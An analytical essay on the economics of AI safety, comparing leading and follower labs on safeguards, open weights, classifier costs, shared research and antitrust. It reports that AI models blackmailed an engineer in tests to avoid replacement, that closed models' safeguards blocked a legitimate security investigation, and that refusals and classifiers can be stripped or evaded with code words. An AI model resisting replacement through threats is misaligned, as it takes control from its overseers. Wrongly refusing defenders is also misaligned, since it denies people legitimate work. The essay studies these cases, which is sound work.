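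The Institute points out that Chinese companies nonetheless often follow voluntary standards, and even drafts, to stay in the government's good graces, and that this may partly explain why they make few safety pledges of their own. For example, in October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce proposed banning the export of AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure or government networks. Ding and Anderson report that within weeks Tencent had reduced the hacking functions of its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot had done something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba released its flagship Qwen model without the weights.

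### Why open weights matter separately

Publishing a model's weights weakens its safeguards, even if the developer has spent heavily on them. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the developer's classifiers and monitoring, and can remove its refusals. CAISI's refusal rates therefore show only how hard a model is to misuse through prompts.

Suppose that a published model refuses a share R of harmful requests, and that a share u of those requests go to copies whose users have stripped out the refusals and which answer everything. The share of harmful requests that get an answer is then

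1 − R(1 − u)

| Share of requests sent to stripped copies | Answered if R = 30% | Answered if R = 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 10% |
| Half | 85% | 55% |
| Nine in ten | 97% | 91% |

Good refusal training makes a difference of 60 percentage points if nobody removes it, but only 6 if nine in ten requests go to copies without it. It protects mainly against people who don't look for such a copy. Finding one may take little effort, since one skilled user can remove the training and share the result.

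A developer that keeps its model closed can respond to misuse. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic banned accounts and strengthened its safeguards after discovering that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson. DeepSeek can close accounts on its own service, but anyone who has downloaded the model can keep using it.

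Supporters of open weights reply that defenders also need models without restrictions. When OpenAI's agents broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face, its staff tried to investigate with closed models, including Claude. The models' safeguards misclassified the investigation as an attack and blocked it, so the staff used open-weight models instead. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter in July 2026 urging governments not to prohibit open weights. The Hugging Face case shows that the leaders' safeguards can hinder defenders, though leaders could also reduce this problem by giving verified defenders fewer restrictions.

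An open-weight developer can still test a model before release, delay the release, or leave out a dangerous ability. Zhipu held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), and promised to limit the most sensitive hacking functions to verified users. The delay seems to have achieved little, since Irregular saw no refusals afterwards and Anthropic, a competitor, said that fairly simple techniques bypassed the safeguards. Leaving an ability out, as Tencent and Moonshot say they have done, is more promising, because removing a model's refusals doesn't teach it a skill it never learned. A user could still try to train the model in that skill, and outsiders don't yet know how hard that would be.

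### How large the gap is, and where evidence is missing

Followers skip some safeguards, and some followers skip more than others. Meta has nearly caught up with the leaders in publishing tests of dangerous abilities, while DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral had published none for the models in the Index. DeepSeek trailed the leaders by 86 percentage points in refusing openly malicious requests in 2025, but the gap looks far smaller for GLM-5.2, at least on hacking. For hacking tasks with no stated malicious purpose, the main difference is that the leaders run classifiers, which a downloaded model comes without.

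There is much less evidence about the followers' own online services. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and did not test the version that Zhipu hosts, which may have its own filters. Followers that keep their models closed could have better protection than these tests suggest, or none.

A former State Department official recalls in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but that the results stayed inside the government for months. CAICT, a state-affiliated research institute in China, also tests models. It found high risks in Chinese models but anonymized most of the results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, so customers can't use those results to choose a safer model.

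No one knows how much harm the missing safeguards cause, either. The Institute's reviewers noted that none of the nine companies, including the leaders, had run a controlled trial to test whether the model under review makes people better at causing harm.

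## Safety research as a public good

Leading labs have published methods for training refusals, building classifiers and looking for hidden misbehaviour. Anyone can read them for free, so a follower with weak safeguards doesn't have to invent better ones. How much this helps depends on what the leaders choose to publish and whether followers use it.

### When a safety result becomes public

A safety method is non-rival from the start, but it becomes a public good only when a lab publishes it, because until then the lab can keep it secret or share it with a few chosen competitors.

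In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to tell one another about weaknesses in their models, attempts to attack them, and dangerous new capabilities. The Forum's *Progress Update* from February 2026 reports that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the arrangement to develop guidance and test data for biology and hacking requests that could serve good or bad purposes.

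*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists the members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The arrangement therefore excludes Mistral and every Chinese follower. Keeping this material private makes sense because a collection of working jailbreaks would help attackers. The Forum planned to try sharing with outside companies, starting with other frontier developers, but this may still leave out the followers with the weakest safeguards.

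### Why labs publish

Publishing safety research helps a lab hire, because many researchers want public credit for their work. It also builds a reputation for taking safety seriously, which may help with regulators and corporate customers. Some labs' leaders think advanced AI could be catastrophic, which gives them a reason to want rivals' models to be safe, whatever the effect on sales.

A lab that cares only about profit can have a similar reason, because an accident at one company can hurt the whole industry. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) makes the comparison with nuclear power. (Trout works for a company in the AI insurance business, though it did not fund the research.) After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, every American nuclear operator faced a public and regulatory backlash, and the operators concluded that they were "hostages of each other". After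 Fukushima in 2011, Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years.

Careless companies can free-ride on an industry's shared reputation, which can also give companies a reason to keep quiet about safety problems. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging information about both companies began to come out, and other plant owners pressed the two to settle. AI labs that share a reputation might likewise tell one another about a safety problem but not tell the public.

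### Why labs keep safety work to themselves

Much safety work probably stays unpublished because writing a paper takes weeks and many results are small improvements that only matter inside the company that made them. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work wasn't published and that OpenAI should do more to release it.

Labs also have commercial reasons to withhold research. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become especially wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than rivals'.

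Anthropic's experience shows why a lab might worry that publishing safety findings will bring it bad press. In May 2025 it published a test in which Claude Opus 4, playing an assistant at a fictional company, threatened to expose an engineer's affair to avoid being replaced. Much of the coverage treated this as a problem with Claude in particular. The next month Anthropic ran a similar test that included other developers' models. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80% and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

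Safety knowledge can also be a selling point. Hauke Sandhaus and colleagues studied in 2025 why self-driving car companies rarely share crash data, and found that some regard what they learn from crashes as a competitive advantage. AI labs could likewise treat methods that make models more reliable as a competitive advantage, or withhold a method until customers or regulators start to demand it. Outsiders can't see what a lab has withheld, so how often this happens is conjecture.

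The hardest cases are methods that improve both safety and capability. For example, researchers who work on supervising models that are better than people at a task look for ways to judge answers that nobody can easily check. A lab could use the same techniques to train a stronger model, so publishing them would help every follower catch up, including those with no interest in safety.

### An alignment method that became a product

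Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the best-known example. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published it in 2017 as a way to teach a machine a goal that nobody could write down as a formula. People compared pairs of short video clips of the machine's behaviour, and a second model learned to give each clip a score r such that

P(people prefer A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

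If A scores one point more than B, the model predicts that people will prefer A about 73% of the time. The machine was then trained to raise its score. One simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour.

OpenAI applied the method to language models. In 2022 it reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Training the full-sized model to follow instructions took less than 2% of the computing used to pretrain GPT-3. ChatGPT, released that November, used the same approach, and soon nearly every chatbot developer did too. The method made models more polite and less likely to help with crimes, but it also made them much easier to use, and therefore much easier to sell.

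Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) helped start the commercial race that now puts pressure on safety work, and people who worry about AI risk still disagree about whether publishing it was a mistake. Paul Christiano, the lead researcher on the 2017 paper "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", defended the work in 2023. He argued that it had a fairly small effect on the speed of AI progress, and that researchers needed to get basic methods working before they could study harder alignment problems. Follower developers adopted RLHF voluntarily because it improved their products.

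### What followers have taken up

Anthropic published its constitutional training method, a descendant of RLHF, in December 2022. A model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a list of written principles, and then an AI judge, instead of a person, chooses between pairs of answers. In December 2024, DeepSeek reported that it had used this approach to train its V3 model, with V3's own judgements as the feedback, and that this raised the model's scores in subjective evaluations. So DeepSeek used a method that Anthropic had designed to make models harmless at least partly to make answers better.

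Followers also use and publish safety classifiers. In 2023, Meta released Llama Guard, a Llama model trained on about 14,000 examples to label prompts and answers as safe or unsafe. Anyone can download it and run it alongside another model. Alibaba released a similar family, Qwen3Guard, in September 2025. It covers 119 languages, and its smallest version has 0.6 billion parameters.

Testing tools have spread as well. In the 2025 *Nature* version of the R1 paper, DeepSeek tested the model on several public safety benchmarks, including a set of attack conversations released by Anthropic. Moonshot tested Kimi K2 with Promptfoo, an open-source tool that generates hostile prompts. Testing doesn't ensure that developers fix the problems they find, and CAISI could still easily jailbreak the updated R1 in September 2025.

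Followers also contribute to safety research that leaders can use. Most of the experiments on refusals and inherited traits in the earlier sections used Qwen or Llama models, because outsiders can train those models and examine their weights, which they can't do with Claude or GPT. Upadhyay and colleagues count more than 60 peer-reviewed studies that used models derived from Llama to develop ways of attacking, defending or interpreting language models. A follower that publishes its weights removes some protection against misuse, but it also gives safety researchers a model to study, which weakens the charge that it contributes nothing.

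### Why free methods go unused

Followers can read published safety methods for free, but they need computing power to use them. A classifier has to process every request and answer for as long as the service runs. It also blocks some harmless questions, and a follower competing with better-known companies may not want to annoy its customers. Refusal training needs less computing power, but it can also make a model refuse harmless questions if the developer does it badly.

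Using published safety research well takes skilled staff. Tang and Yen tried two public methods for making their distilled models safer, and one backfired badly. A developer without experienced staff might well choose that one. Economists call the ability to use other people's research *absorptive capacity*, and companies mostly acquire it by doing their own research. Blomquist and colleagues add that some safety measures may require advanced capabilities. A lab without a strong model, for example, can't use one to monitor its other models.

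Customers also reward some kinds of safety more than others. Trout points out that a company whose model stopped inventing facts would gain a large advantage, so developers have a strong incentive to work on that. Few customers would pay more for a model that is less likely to contribute to a rare catastrophe, since most of the benefit would go to other people. Trout cites a survey of machine-learning researchers that fits this account. About 70% thought safety research should have more priority than it gets, but fewer answered "much more" when the question's examples of safety research included everyday problems such as biased decisions.

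A follower is therefore most likely to adopt the methods that improve its product. It probably skips those that protect outsiders, which are the subject of the complaint about missing safeguards.

### Whether better research can widen the gap

Some people in the AI safety movement argue that safety research can make things worse if nobody requires labs to use it. In their account, careful labs adopt each new safeguard while reckless labs ignore it. The careful labs slow down, because safeguards take computing power and failed tests delay releases. Investors then favour the reckless labs, which use their stronger models to build the next ones faster, and eventually the most capable lab is one that never cared about safety. They conclude that money should move from technical research to campaigning for rules.

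Suppose a lab adopts a safeguard whenever the safeguard is worth more to it than it costs. A careful lab values a safeguard at 10 and a reckless one values it at 2. If researchers invent a version that costs 6, only the careful lab adopts it, which leaves that lab with 6 less to spend on everything else. If they then reduce the cost to 1.5, both labs adopt it, and the careful lab saves 4.5.

By this reasoning, inventing expensive safeguards widens the gap and making them cheaper closes it. The same research programme often does both, since somebody has to build a safeguard before anyone can make it cheaper. Constitutional training shows how a cheaper method can spread, because it uses a model for some of the work that RLHF needed people to do. But in the example the reckless lab will not adopt any version that costs more than 2, and a lab that sees no value in a safeguard will not adopt it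 if it costs anything.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that careful labs fall behind. In late 2026 Anthropic had both the best grade in the Future of Life Institute's safety index and the highest-scoring public model on Artificial Analysis's index. One company at one moment isn't conclusive, but the example is hard to reconcile with a large competitive penalty for safety work. Even if the argument is right, a safeguard that only careful labs use still makes their own models safer, and those labs often have the most dangerous models.

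### Public grants and the labs' own fund

Governments have traditionally responded to underinvestment in research by paying for it. A grant covers the researchers' costs in advance, so it doesn't matter that they can't charge for the result. AISI runs one such fund, the Alignment Project. A British government announcement from February 2026, reposted by the grants website Granted AI, says £27 million would be available through the fund. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of that, and Microsoft was among the other supporters.

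*UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (Griffin, 2026) reports that the first round drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries and produced 60 grants, or about one for every thirteen applicants. Griffin says the grants used the whole £27 million, an average of £450,000 each, but the government said only that the money was available, and Griffin also mentions a second round. Some of the rejected proposals were surely poor, but a shortage of people willing to do the work doesn't seem to be the main constraint.

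The labs have a smaller fund, the AI Safety Fund, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up with several philanthropists in October 2023. It has a little over $10 million in total, according to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The first round of grants paid only for research on models already in use, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. The Forum took over the fund after the Meridian Institute, the separate non-profit that had run it, announced its own closure in June 2025.

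In December 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced more than $5 million for 11 projects, chosen from over 100 proposals. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists work on detecting scheming by AI agents, testing whether models help people attack industrial control systems, and finding biological threats that imitate known proteins. The Forum has said that any money left in the fund will go to narrow projects on urgent problems.

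The fund is the cost-sharing solution to the four-lab problem, since four competitors jointly pay for results that others can use. But it is small, equal to about a tenth of the cost of one foundation model, which Upadhyay and colleagues put at roughly $100 million using a 2023 figure. The labs certainly spend much more on their own safety teams, though they rarely disclose how much. The labs also now control the fund, even though it is supposed to support independent evaluation of their models. This was less of a concern while Meridian ran it.

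### Joint research and antitrust law

Labs could also do more research together. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) lists several ways, such as testing each other's models, reporting accidents and near misses to one another, and pooling computing power, which would help smaller labs most. OpenAI and Anthropic ran a joint evaluation in 2025, but only on models they had already released. Felstead suggests they may have left out unreleased models for fear of the competition authorities.

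The relevant American law is the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A joint safety test would almost certainly fall under the rule of reason and would probably be upheld. An agreement to stop training when a model shows a dangerous ability is riskier for the labs, because it limits competitors' output, which is a classic way to raise prices.

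A law from the 1980s, now called the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, further protects joint research. It requires courts to judge such research under the rule of reason, and it can limit a successful plaintiff to actual damages instead of triple damages. But it excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead proposes that Congress extend it to temporary pauses in response to specific dangers. The two federal competition agencies could also issue new guidelines for cooperation between competitors to replace those they withdrew in December 2024.

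*OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) reports that by September 2026 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had been cooperating on safety for several weeks. Anthropic had proposed a limited government waiver of antitrust law, but OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the three didn't need one, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. Officials were also sceptical. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson saying that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". The acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division offered to meet any lab with a specific concern. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request for an exemption a ruse.

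The sceptics are probably right that antitrust law doesn't stop labs from sharing safety research. A 2014 statement by the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission says that companies may normally share technical information about cyberattacks, and sharing safety findings is similar as long as labs leave out prices and product plans. But Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* argues that existing law only partly protects agreements to pause development. Antitrust law also gives followers some protection. Mondaq advises labs to consider whether their cooperation excludes anyone, and a group of leading labs that shared safety methods only among themselves might do that.

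### Small models for outside researchers

Upadhyay and colleagues propose requiring leading labs to contribute research material instead of money. Any lab that released a frontier model would have to publish a small "analog" of it within one to three months. The analog would have 0.5% to 5% as many parameters as the frontier model, and the lab would train it on the same data and distil the frontier model into it. Outsiders would get the weights, a description of the data and the training scripts under a permissive licence. They could look for safety methods that carry over to the frontier model.

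The proposal estimates a cost of $92,759 for an analog with 8 billion parameters: $70,053 for training it from scratch, $12,290 for distillation, $8,603 for safety training, and the rest for three years of hosting. Analogs of the largest models would probably cost more. An analog of a model the size of Kimi K3 would need between 14 and 140 billion parameters. If training costs rise in proportion to size, it would cost between $160,000 and $1.6 million, which a leading lab could still easily afford.

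It is less certain whether methods developed on an analog would work on its original. Besides the experiment with the planted trigger, Upadhyay and colleagues cite one in which seven steering vectors from Llama models with 1 or 3 billion parameters worked as well in an 8-billion-parameter model as vectors made for it. Those models differ in size by a factor of eight at most, while an analog could be 200 times smaller than its original. The proposal concedes that some behaviour may appear only in frontier models. For example, an 8-billion-parameter model can't carry out a 32-step attack on a network, so researchers can't use it to learn how to stop one.

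Analogs would also be useful to copiers. Each would already have learned from the leader's model, and anyone could inspect its weights and use it as a teacher without breaking any terms. Under the proposal, labs would check before release that an analog doesn't let others extract capabilities, but they would also publish the scripts. A small model would be a weak teacher for a company like Moonshot, though perhaps a good one for a start-up.

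### An insurance pool that pays for research

Trout's proposal is based on the observation that a single insurer covering every leading lab would benefit from nearly all the safety research it paid for. When a lab publishes a safety method, part of the benefit goes to its competitors. An insurer that also covers those competitors would gain that part as well, because their accidents cost it money.

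Governments would have to intervene, because few insurers want to cover catastrophes caused by a new technology. Trout would require the few developers at the very frontier to carry at least $2 billion of cover each for named catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons and failures of critical infrastructure. A developer couldn't use its own insurance company to meet the requirement. Insurers told Trout they might cover a few hundred million dollars for a yearly premium of 6 to 10% of the amount covered, but cover much beyond $500 million would be unavailable. Trout wants governments to encourage the labs to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If they didn't, the government could compel insurance companies to provide the cover together.

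At the same 6 to 10%, a lab would pay $120 million to $200 million a year in premiums for $2 billion of cover. If four labs did so and the mutual spent 5% of the premiums on research, it would spend $24 million to $40 million a year, at least twice what the AI Safety Fund has had in total. The 5% is an illustration, since Trout doesn't give a figure.

The model is again nuclear power. After Three Mile Island, American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and does research, and a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. Operators must belong to the institute to buy the mutual's insurance, and inspection results affect their premiums. Trout regards this as unusually effective self-regulation. But operators organised only after the accident, even though since 1975 the law had made every operator share the cost of a major accident anywhere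 in the country. The system also depends on a government regulator that can withdraw a plant's licence.

Trout expects an insurer to fund ways of controlling and testing the models its customers already sell, but not a completely new way of building safe AI. If labs were liable only for negligence, the insurer might prefer to keep standards low, because courts judge negligence largely by what the rest of the industry does. Trout therefore favours strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was.

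The nuclear comparison is weakest for followers. Every American reactor operator needs an American licence, so none could stay outside the pool. Trout's requirement would cover only companies at the very frontier, and an American law could hardly reach a developer in Hangzhou that publishes its weights. Followers could read any research the pool published without paying a premium, and the pool could not make them use it.

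## What safeguards cost, and whether skipping them makes a model cheaper

A follower that skips safeguards saves money and can charge less, which might draw customers away from a more careful lab. Whether this threatens the careful lab depends on how large the saving is.

Safety research, tests for dangerous abilities, red-teaming (paying people to attack the model), audits and security against theft are fixed costs, which stay about the same however many people use the model. The cost of classifiers and monitoring grows with the number of queries. Developers also lose revenue when safeguards block harmless requests, delay a release or keep a product from some customers.

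### Classifiers and monitoring

The best cost figures come from Anthropic, which uses classifiers to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers write a "constitution", a list of what Claude may and may not discuss, and train the classifiers on examples that a model generates from it. In the 2025 version, one classifier read the user's prompt and another read Claude's answer as it appeared and could cut it off partway. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifiers added 23.7% to the computing power needed to run the model. Claude also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests, or about 19 in a sample of 5,000 conversations, which Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* page describes as not statistically significant.

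A year later, Anthropic had cut the computing its classifiers needed by more than 95%. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first had one classifier read the prompt and the answer together. This made it harder for attackers to agree on a code with Claude, such as calling dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", but it took 50% more computing than the old system. They then added a smaller classifier that checked all traffic first and passed only the suspicious 10% to the larger one. The smaller classifier used about a third as much computing as the larger one, so together they used about 43% (1/3 + 1/10) of what the larger one would need to check everything.

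Finally, they replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of numbers that Claude already produces while writing its answer. For a model with 27 billion parameters, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. The probe therefore adds almost no computation, and because it passes on only 5.5% of traffic, the safeguard's total computation falls to about an eighth of what the pair of classifiers needed.

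| System | Added computing, old system = 100 | Share of real traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found per million attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One classifier reading both | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then large classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

If the old system added 23.7% to compute, the new one adds about 0.8%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives about 1% for Claude Opus 4. This reduction in compute is more convincing than the 87% fall in refusals that Anthropic also advertises, from 0.38% to 0.05%. Most of that fall did not come from the new design, because the old design refused only 0.073% of traffic when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt it for comparison.

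The percentage would be higher for a cheap model. Suppose running the large classifier costs $0.50 per million tokens. Using it on 5.5% of traffic adds 2.75 cents per million tokens, which is a 1.4% increase for a model that costs $2 per million tokens to run and a 9% increase for one that costs 30 cents. Small models are usually less dangerous, though, and may not need this protection.

These classifiers also cover only weapons of mass destruction. A lab that wants to block help with hacking or watch for misbehaving agents has to pay for other safeguards. Anthropic screens every action taken by the roughly 30,000 Claude agents on its main internal research platform. In August 2026 the system made more than a billion decisions and blocked over 21,000 actions, about one in 47,000. Anthropic has not published what the screening costs.

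### Research, testing and compliance

Safety research is probably the largest fixed cost. In September 2026, Anthropic published figures on its research computing alongside its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research in one sample week in July went to safety. Anthropic calls this share conservative because it counted projects as capability work when they advanced safety and capability equally.

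Anthropic's S-1, the prospectus American companies file before selling shares to the public, makes it possible to turn this percentage into dollars. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates from the filing, published on October 26, 2026, that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of the year. If 6% of that went to safety, the safety share was about $360 million, or $710 million a year. This is only a rough estimate, because one week in July may not be typical and Anthropic hasn't disclosed its actual safety spending.

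| Share of research computing that goes to safety | Cost in the first half of 2026 | Cost per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 6%, Anthropic's sample week | $0.36 billion | 2 cents |
| 20% | $1.19 billion | 7 cents |
| One third | $1.98 billion | 12 cents |

The higher rows apply two well-known proposals to Anthropic's spending. In 2023, OpenAI promised to use 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to align superintelligent AI (Gan 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). That amount would be a much smaller share of the computing power OpenAI uses now. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

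Safety staff salaries add to these costs. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the blogger thezvi. If one in ten worked on safety and each cost the company $500,000 a year, that would add $265 million and bring the total to nearly $1 billion a year, or about 3 cents per dollar of revenue.

Testing the classifiers is cheap by comparison. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on every forbidden question. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent about 4,700 hours on it. At $200 an hour, that time would cost less than $1 million. Testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon takes scarcer experts and probably costs more. Securing a model's weights against theft may cost far more, but a lab would pay for much of that anyway to protect its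 business.

Regulators' cost estimates are of limited use for frontier models. In 2021, the European Commission estimated that its proposed AI Act would cost the supplier of an average high-risk system, worth about €170,000, between €6,000 and €7,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking compliance. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants. Legislators added duties for developers of general-purpose models after the estimate was made. California's SB 53, from 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. The leaders already had frameworks, so a law like this mostly adds paperwork for them. Fifty compliance staff at $400,000 each would cost $20 million a year. A follower that has never tested for dangerous abilities would have to start testing, with less revenue to pay for it. This is one reason lawmakers exempt small firms.

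Some safety research may get cheaper. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an April 2026 experiment in which nine Claude agents spent a combined 800 hours on an open-ended safety problem, using about $18,000 of computing. They closed 97% of the performance gap they were working on, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. The result comes from Anthropic and concerns one problem where progress could be scored, which is not true of much safety research.

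### Lost revenue

Wrong refusals now cost very little on average. If Anthropic lost revenue in proportion to the 0.05% of requests that its classifiers block, it would have lost about $8 million of its $16.3 billion revenue in the first half of 2026. Some of the blocked requests were presumably harmful, so the loss from harmless ones would be smaller. If the classifiers had blocked 0.38% of requests, the total loss would have been $62 million. But refusals are concentrated among people such as biologists, who may cancel their whole subscription after a few refusals.

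When a lab is short of computing power, classifiers and safety research cost more than their computing bill, because the lab could have sold that computing to customers. Anthropic says demand for Claude has consistently exceeded what it can supply. It earned nearly $7 for every dollar it spent on computing for paying customers, so its $360 million of safety computing might have brought in up to $2.4 billion if sold to customers. The actual figure would probably have been lower, because selling more would probably have meant lower prices. By the same reasoning, a 1% classifier overhead could cost up to 1% of revenue, rather than 1% of the much smaller computing bill.

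Delay is potentially the largest cost. Anthropic told investors that new models drive usage and revenue, and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to remain competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or $5.6 billion a month. If a new model would raise that by a fifth, a two-week delay would cost over $500 million in revenue. Some of that revenue would only be postponed, but a short delay could still cost as much as a year of safety research. Anthropic also delayed training a powerful model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), which gives no estimate of the cost.

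Developers also lose customers when they restrict who may use a model or for what. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let its tools be used in some offensive operations, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, which cites Politico. A leading developer that blocks suspected distillers gives up their fees, though it presumably gains more by stopping them from copying its model.

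### The safety cost edge

The *safety cost edge* is the amount by which a follower can undercut a leader because it spends less on safety. If the follower spends nothing, the edge per unit sold is

safety cost edge = F/V + q

where F is the leader's fixed safety cost per year, V is the number of units it sells per year, and q is the cost of its safeguards on each unit. A convenient unit is a million tokens.

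Suppose a leader spends $500 million a year on fixed safety costs and sells a quadrillion tokens a year. The fixed cost is then $0.50 per million tokens. If running the model costs $2 per million tokens and classifiers add 5%, they cost another $0.10, so a follower that avoids both costs has an advantage of $0.60 per million tokens.

| Case | Fixed cost per million tokens | Classifiers | Safety cost edge |
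|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $0.50 | $0.10 | $0.60 |
| Classifiers add 1% | $0.50 | $0.02 | $0.52 |
| Classifiers add 24% | $0.50 | $0.48 | $0.98 |
| Half the volume | $1.00 | $0.10 | $1.10 |
| Half the volume, classifiers add 24% | $1.00 | $0.48 | $1.48 |

Now that classifiers are cheap, nearly all of followers' cost advantage comes from the leader's fixed costs, and its size depends mostly on how many tokens the leader sells. A leader that loses half its customers to followers has to spread the same research costs over fewer tokens, so its disadvantage grows.

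A follower that does spend something on safety has a smaller edge. If it spends f a year, sells v units and pays q′ for safeguards on each one, the edge is

(F/V − f/v) + (q − q′)

Suppose a follower uses the leaders' published methods and spends only $50 million a year on safety, but sells a tenth as much as the leader. Its fixed cost is $0.50 per million tokens, the same as the leader's, so its only remaining cost advantage is in classifiers. A small follower therefore can't easily match a leader's safeguards at a lower safety cost per token, even though it does none of the research.

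The formula gives average costs, but companies don't set prices from averages alone. Once a leader has paid for safety research, that cost is the same whether the company charges $3 or $10, so the most profitable price depends mainly on what customers will pay and the cost of serving one more customer. The fixed cost affects prices only in the longer run, because a company that can't recover it will cut the research or leave the market. Classifier costs affect prices sooner because they add to the cost of serving each customer.

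### How the edge compares with the price gap

The gap between leaders' and followers' prices is much larger than $0.60. The table shows the developers' list prices at the end of 2025, in dollars per million tokens. The last column is based on three input tokens for every output token.

| Model | Input | Output | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $5.00 | $25.00 | $10.00 |
| GPT-5 | $1.25 | $10.00 | $3.44 |
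| DeepSeek V3.2 | $0.28 | $0.42 | $0.32 |
| GPT-5 nano | $0.05 | $0.40 | $0.14 |

Claude Opus 4.5 cost about $9.70 more than DeepSeek V3.2 on average. The illustrative edge of $0.60 would explain 6% of that gap, and the highest case in the earlier table, $1.48, would explain 15%. OpenAI runs one of the largest safety programmes in the industry, yet it sold its smallest GPT-5 model, GPT-5 nano, for less than half the price of V3.2. GPT-5 nano was much less capable than V3.2, but its price shows that a leader can recover its safety costs mostly from its expensive models.

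Safety costs are small next to other factors that affect prices. In September 2026, Anthropic said Claude Opus 5.5 cost about 40% less than Opus 5 for the same tasks, through a lower price and greater efficiency, without reducing Anthropic's margins. That lowered customers' costs far more than abandoning safety research could have.

According to Anthropic's accounts, about 15 cents of each dollar it earned in the first half of 2026 paid for running Claude for customers, and 19 cents paid for marketing and fees to partners such as cloud companies. At least 36 cents went on computing for training, research and internal use, including the 2 cents or so for safety. An otherwise identical rival that did no safety research and ran no classifiers could charge about 97 cents where Anthropic charges a dollar, even counting its savings on safety salaries. A rival that paid only the same running costs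 as Anthropic could charge 15 cents.

Open-weight models come close to this second case. Any hosting company can download DeepSeek's model and sell access to it without paying for the research behind it, so competition between hosts pushes the price towards the cost of running the model. The developer also saves on research when it copies from a leader.

Followers' models can also cost less to run because they are smaller or better designed, though Kimi K3 is very large. Hardware probably raises costs for the Chinese followers, because export controls keep the best chips from them. Some followers may be selling below cost. Alibaba, for example, can afford to make little on its models if they bring customers to its cloud business. Outsiders can't separate these causes without the followers' accounts, but each could easily make a bigger difference than the few cents that leaders spend on safety.

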